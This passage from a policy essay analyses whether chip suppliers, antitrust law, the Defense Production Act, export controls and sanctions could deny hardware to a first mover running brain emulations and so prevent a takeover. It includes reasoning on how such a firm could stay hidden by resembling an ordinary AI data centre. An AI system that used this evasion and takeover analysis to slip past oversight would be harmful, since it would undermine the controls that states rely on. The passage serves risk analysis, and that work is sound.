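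A refusal would work only against a newcomer. Large users of computing already have long-term contracts, and TechInsights finds that these are becoming more common among large buyers of memory. If the first mover had signed such contracts before it had a working emulation, suppliers that refused it would be breaking them and might have to pay damages, unless a clause allowed them to stop.

Many suppliers have bought shares in their customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. ASML, which doesn't sell to AI companies, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the French developer Mistral AI in 2025. AMD instead gave its customer OpenAI the right to acquire about 10% of AMD for almost nothing, provided that OpenAI bought enough of its chips and AMD's share price rose.

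A supplier that has invested in the first mover has more to lose by refusing to sell to it. If the supplier owned a tenth of the company, refusing would lose it the sale and a tenth of whatever the company might be worth as the sole owner of emulated labour. The shares would pay off if the first mover made trillions of dollars and went on obeying the law. After a takeover, the shares, like any other promise, would be worth only what the winner chose to pay. A supplier is therefore most likely to invest if it expects great commercial success and doesn't take the danger of a takeover seriously.

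Chip and cloud companies have already faced a more distant warning. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. No major supplier refused to serve their companies as a result, and several have since invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison isn't exact, because the statement concerned AI as a whole, and refusing to supply one company would have done little to reduce that risk. Still, it counts against the idea that suppliers would give up large profits because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

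A supplier might also demand a copy of the emulation and run emulated workers itself. Suppliers and customers already overlap in AI. Haranas reports that Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, entered the list of the ten largest cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026. But if the first mover gave a copy to only one supplier, the others would have a much stronger reason to unite against the first mover.

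### How suppliers would know whom to refuse

A first mover that hides behind an ordinary business, as Shulman suggested, would not have to persuade suppliers to sell to it. A cloud company might still notice that the matrix circuits were idle, the memory was full and the processors were constantly exchanging small messages. Few customers would rent 20,000 AI chips without using the matrix circuits, which are what make the chips expensive. But simulations of weather or molecules can look similar, and a distilled emulation would look exactly like any other AI model.

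Even a good test would flag many innocent customers, because first movers are rare. Suppose one of a cloud company's 100 largest customers is secretly running emulations, and the company's test detects such a customer 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it would flag about six customers, each with a 15% chance of being the first mover. The company would lose a lot of business if it refused all six, and time if it investigated them first. Weeks of investigation would be acceptable if the first mover were growing slowly.

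Suppliers that had identified the customer would then have to agree that it was dangerous. When Shulman described his takeover scenario in 2008, Hanson replied that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Both men had thought about emulations for years and still disagreed completely, so the heads of three memory companies might well disagree too. After a public demonstration of a working emulation, they would take the technology seriously, but they still would not know what its owner intended.

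### What the law allows

A company may generally choose its customers unless it is trying to create or maintain a monopoly, as the US Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). But companies that agree with each other to refuse a customer may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade.

The leading case is *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959). Klor's, a small appliance shop in San Francisco, said the department store next door had persuaded ten national manufacturers and their distributors to refuse to supply it or to supply it only on worse terms. The lower courts dismissed the complaint because customers could still buy the same brands from hundreds of other shops. The Supreme Court disagreed and treated such boycotts as illegal in themselves, however small the victim.

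The Supreme Court later narrowed its rule against group boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that this was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Otherwise a court must weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Three firms that make all the world's fast memory clearly have market power. Their motive might still affect whether the stricter rule applied, since the Court has mostly reserved it for boycotts that protect the participants from competition. Cloud companies planning to sell emulated labour themselves would fit that description much better than memory makers who feared a takeover.

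Suppliers might not be able to defend a joint refusal on grounds of public safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. Suppliers could reply that they objected to one customer's plans rather than to competition, and no court has ruled on anything like a joint refusal to sell that was meant to prevent a takeover.

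European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, unless they bring economic benefits that consumers share and meet other conditions. Article 102 can also forbid a dominant company from refusing to supply an essential product, so ASML would have to be careful even if it acted alone. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which for ASML would have been about €3.3 billion in 2025.

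Antitrust law would not matter much to executives who believed that a takeover was weeks away, because investigations take years and the penalties are small compared with losing the company. The law is more of an obstacle beforehand, when the danger still looks remote. To be ready to refuse together at short notice, suppliers would have to meet in advance, agree on the warning signs and promise one another to act, and a lawyer would advise them not to. Suppliers would run less legal risk if they decided separately and in public. When Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service to Parler, after finding hardly any evidence of an agreement.

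## Whether governments would block the first team or supply it

A government can order every supplier under its authority to refuse a customer, and the suppliers then don't have to trust one another or fear an antitrust suit. It can also take computers away from other users and give them to the first team.

### Seizing the project or supporting it

In the comments on Hanson's 2008 post, Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood emulations would leave them in private hands. Cheap copies would push wages below what a person needs to live on and upset the military balance between states. Democracies would have to either deny emulations the vote or hand them political power. Shulman thought a government would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than emulations. He expected it to seize the technology under national-security laws, then assign the project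 a large part of the country's server farms.

Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are good only for war, while states would adopt emulations like any other technology that cuts costs. But he allowed that governments might take sides, and mentioned that a leading project might hire them to slow down its competitors.

The United States treated nuclear energy much as Shulman would expect. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the sole owner of nuclear fuel and the plants that produced it, and companies could not own reactors until 1954. Its treatment of AI has so far been closer to Hanson's prediction. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles 2026). *Trump memo pushes national security agencies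 to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta 2026) describes a June memo that calls for deeper partnerships with these companies and directs agencies to guard the data centres they use from foreign adversaries.

Whether the government owns the project or only supports it matters little for the first mover's hardware supply. A president who saw a private company as a national asset could send it chips without nationalising it. Hanson's view about ownership is therefore compatible with Shulman's view about the server farms.

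### What a government could hand over

The main American law for this purpose is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Title I lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require private businesses to put certain contracts ahead of their other work. A first mover with a priority contract would go to the front of the queue for new chips but would still wait five to seven months for them. To supply hardware sooner, the government would have to reassign data centres that are already running.

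It is uncertain whether the Act allows that. The original version also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, without relying on any statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. A first mover that lost its borrowed data centres after 55 days would still have used them for almost a third of a six-month lead.

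The Act may soon lapse. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that it would expire in December 2026 and that nobody had tested it against the most advanced AI models. It had also lapsed for some weeks in late 2025. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill amending the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would stop the president from controlling the general civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. That limit would hardly affect a project that needed the chips for six months.

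Presidents have used the Act readily. In March 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, and the company took until about the end of August to complete 30,000 of them. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports that he used it in June 2026 to increase weapons production after the war with Iran had depleted American stocks. The Act has also come up in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand in February that it open its technology to wider military use (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that the law has become a general tool of economic intervention because presidents keep expanding what counts as national defence, but a working brain emulation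 would fit even a narrow definition.

The Defense Production Act could help the US government block a customer, because one part of it lets companies make agreements with one another at the government's request and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists this part among the few provisions that don't expire. Congress wrote it to increase supplies, so using it to let companies jointly refuse to sell would stretch its purpose.

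Other governments have similar powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, and China's defence mobilisation law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks. A state can take over a chip company quickly, but the company may be of little use to it if part of the production is abroad.

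Governments own little AI hardware. Companies held about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI catalogued in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. El Capitan, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. That is 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Shulman's plan therefore requires commercial data centres.

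The American government could afford to take half of the country's chips for six months. The US Constitution requires it to pay fairly for property it takes, which at $2 per H100 per hour would come to about $63 billion, roughly 7% of a year's defence budget. The disruption might be a bigger deterrent than the cost, because companies and government agencies that relied on AI would suddenly lose much of it.

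### How the United States has limited China's computing

The best recent evidence on whether governments would block the first team comes from US export controls on China. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences to export advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules also cover many products made abroad with American technology. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington research group CSIS, calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. The department extended the controls to more chips and machines in October 2023 and to fast memory in December 2024.

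Export controls have sometimes loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of any such chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American users. In May, the bureau confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

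AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that a US rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to send covered chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre. Foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also formally cancelled a Biden-era system of worldwide licences, which the US had stopped enforcing in early 2025. Between then and the new rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

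The controls on chips are based more on arithmetic speed than on memory, which makes them less effective at limiting emulations. Nvidia's H20 met the limits of its day despite its large memory. Nvidia reportedly sold about a million of them to Chinese buyers in 2024, and the American government did not require a licence until April 2025. A million H20s have enough memory for about 48 pruned emulations, but counting them in H100-equivalents gives only 150,000 chips, which would be enough for seven or eight.

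The restrictions on chipmaking have a similar gap. They apply to processes of 14 or 16 nanometres and finer, so they would not prevent a Chinese factory from making specialised chips like SpiNNaker2 at 22 nanometres.

### How long it took to bring in the allies

American rules alone could not cut China off from advanced chipmaking machines, since ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. While the United States acted alone, toolmakers in other countries used the opportunity to win Chinese customers, according to The Republic of Agora (2024). The Dutch government, under American pressure, had refused since 2019 to let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in wider controls. Japan's controls took effect that July, and Dutch controls on ASML's next-best machines followed in September,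 though some shipments continued until the end of the year.

The American government later rewarded partners that adopted matching export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes how the December 2024 rules exempted such countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. ASML could still sell China older machines, and in 2024 it earned more than a third of its revenue there.

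Taiwan had less choice, because TSMC's factories depend on American equipment. TSMC stopped making chips for the Chinese company Huawei in September 2020, after the United States threatened to penalise any factory that used American equipment to supply Huawei. Taiwan's government added its own licence requirement for sales to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in June 2025.

The United States can stop its own companies much faster than it can persuade other countries. In August 2022 it told Nvidia by letter that exports of its best chips to China immediately required a licence. Japan and the Netherlands are close allies of the United States and mostly agreed with it about the danger, but they took nine to fifteen months after October 2022 to put their new controls fully into force. A first mover with a six-month lead would have finished scaling up by then.

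### What the controls achieved

Chinese companies legally owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Its median estimate is that another 660,000 were smuggled in, about 40% of the combined total. Together these chips make up 8% of the world's stock and could run 83 emulations if each needed 20,000 H100s.

Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, but Nvidia's sales allow a rough estimate. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had built up the same share of the world's stock, it would have 4 million to 5 million H100-equivalents, about 2.4 to 3 times as many as it has. With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, that gap amounts to 11 to 14 months of growth. The estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

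The effect on Chinese factories is harder to measure. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that a lack of essential equipment held up some production. Yet CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well beyond what the controls were meant to permit. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres five years earlier. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, think that tighter controls could somewhat limit China's computing, but that demand for cheap AI services there could speed up the switch to domestic chips.

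Four years of export controls have substantially slowed the growth of China's computing power but not stopped it. Suppliers could in principle enforce a ban on one project more tightly than a ban on a country of 1.4 billion people. But if its emulations needed little hardware, the project could get enough through leakage too small to matter much to the balance between countries.

### The Cold War precedent

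The closest earlier case is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep weapons, nuclear technology and advanced civilian goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, and lasted until 1994. Members worked without a treaty. They agreed unanimously on lists of goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

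Members of CoCom, the Western group that coordinated export controls during the Cold War, disagreed most when the controls hurt their trade. During the Korean War they adopted stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 and most other members soon did the same. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet navy equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale did not become public until 1987.

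Western estimates from the 1980s generally put Soviet computing five to ten years behind, or more. Central planning probably caused much of that gap, so the controls explain only part of it. An embargo works better on computers than on machine tools, because a few smuggled processors add little computing power, whereas a handful of milling machines could make propellers for a whole fleet. CoCom thus gives some reason to think that governments can hold back a rival's computing for decades even if they stop only most of the trade. It gives little reason to expect quick action against a new danger, because its decisions had to be unanimous and one reluctant member could delay them.

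### Whether cloud companies must know their customers

Export controls apply to chips that cross a border, and renting chips over the internet doesn't move them. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years the US government has not treated cloud computing as an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access one of the easiest ways around the controls.

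American officials have tried for years to close the gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it never put the rule into force. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill, which still needed the Senate's approval, would let the department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. In June, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

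The November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). They must check whether customers have direct or indirect owners in countries under an American arms embargo. None of these measures would require a company to ask what a customer is computing, so an American firm running emulations in an American data centre would pass every check.

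A government doesn't need a general rule to stop a team it has identified. Under American sanctions law, the president can forbid all American companies to do business with a named person or firm, which includes renting them computing time, and the order can take effect the same day.

### Three kinds of first mover

How well denial works depends on who has the emulation. The table assumes that a state could take control of half the AI chips its country held at the end of 2025, and that a private firm could rent one data centre the size of Colossus 1. The last column shows how efficient emulations would have to be for the first mover to run 3,200 of them. In the earlier example with λ at 1, that many would be enough to double its knowledge in six months.

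| First mover | H100-equivalents | Emulations at 20,000 each | Emulations at 100 each | Most H100s per emulation if it needs 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.2 million | 360 | 72,000 | 2,250 |
| China | 830,000 | 42 | 8,300 | 260 |
| A state with 1% of the world's chips | 100,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 31 |
| A private firm in hiding | 300,000 | 15 | 3,000 | 94 |

If the United States had the first team, cutting off its supplies would not stop it from using the many chips it already has. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, Taiwan processors and South Korea memory, but the loss would take months to matter, and all three rely on American military protection. China could withhold raw materials. It answered the American chip export rules of December 2024 with export controls on critical minerals, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips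 Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In late 2025 its restrictions on rare earths helped persuade the United States to suspend for a year a new rule against affiliates of blacklisted companies. Such pressure can win concessions in a trade dispute, but a government that expected to control the world within months would have little reason to give way to it.

Rival states would then have to catch up, steal the emulation, negotiate or attack. In Shulman's scenario, an attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. He preferred treaties backed by inspection, since the alternative was to trust the leader's motives. But the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles came six years after talks began, so governments would have to agree on inspections before anybody had a working emulation. Miller feared that the American and Chinese militaries would race instead, each taking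 large risks because it expected the other to do the same.

China is in a position between that of the United States and that of a small state. Export controls have already reduced its hardware, and further refusals to sell it chips could slow its growth. But if each emulation needed no more than 260 H100s, China could run 3,200 of them without importing any more chips.

Denying hardware to the first team is most likely to work if the team belongs to a state with little hardware of its own. Such a state would have to import chips or rent them abroad, and the American government could stop both almost immediately once it knew the state had brain emulations. A buyer that depends on American suppliers can run into trouble quickly. On 15 April 2018 the United States banned its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephones and network equipment, and on 9 May ZTE announced that it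 had ceased its main operations. President Trump then offered to help the company as a favour to China's president, and the ban ended in July after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine.

ZTE needed a constant supply of parts, whereas a small state could keep running the few emulations that fitted on its own chips. To get more hardware, it could offer a copy of the emulation to a larger state. The United States and China would each know that the other might accept if it refused, so a joint refusal would be fragile. A large state would probably acquire the emulation and become a first mover with plenty of hardware. Rivals might also use force, since a small state could not threaten nuclear retaliation. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons.

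A private firm could avoid being blocked by hiding, because a government can't order suppliers to refuse a firm it doesn't know about. To stay hidden, the firm would have to stay small or look like an AI company. If each emulation needed 100 H100s, 3,200 emulations would draw about 350 megawatts. That would have been conspicuous ten years ago but is now ordinary for a large AI data centre. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

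Officials who found the firm could shut it down in a day, because its machines would be in someone else's building and run on the public electricity grid. Shulman instead expects them to replace the firm's managers and keep the emulations running. A hidden firm therefore has more to fear from its own government than from its suppliers, but discovery might make its workforce grow faster, because the state could add its own server farms to the hardware the firm had rented. A foreign intelligence service that found the firm first would have good reason to copy the emulation secretly before warning anyone.
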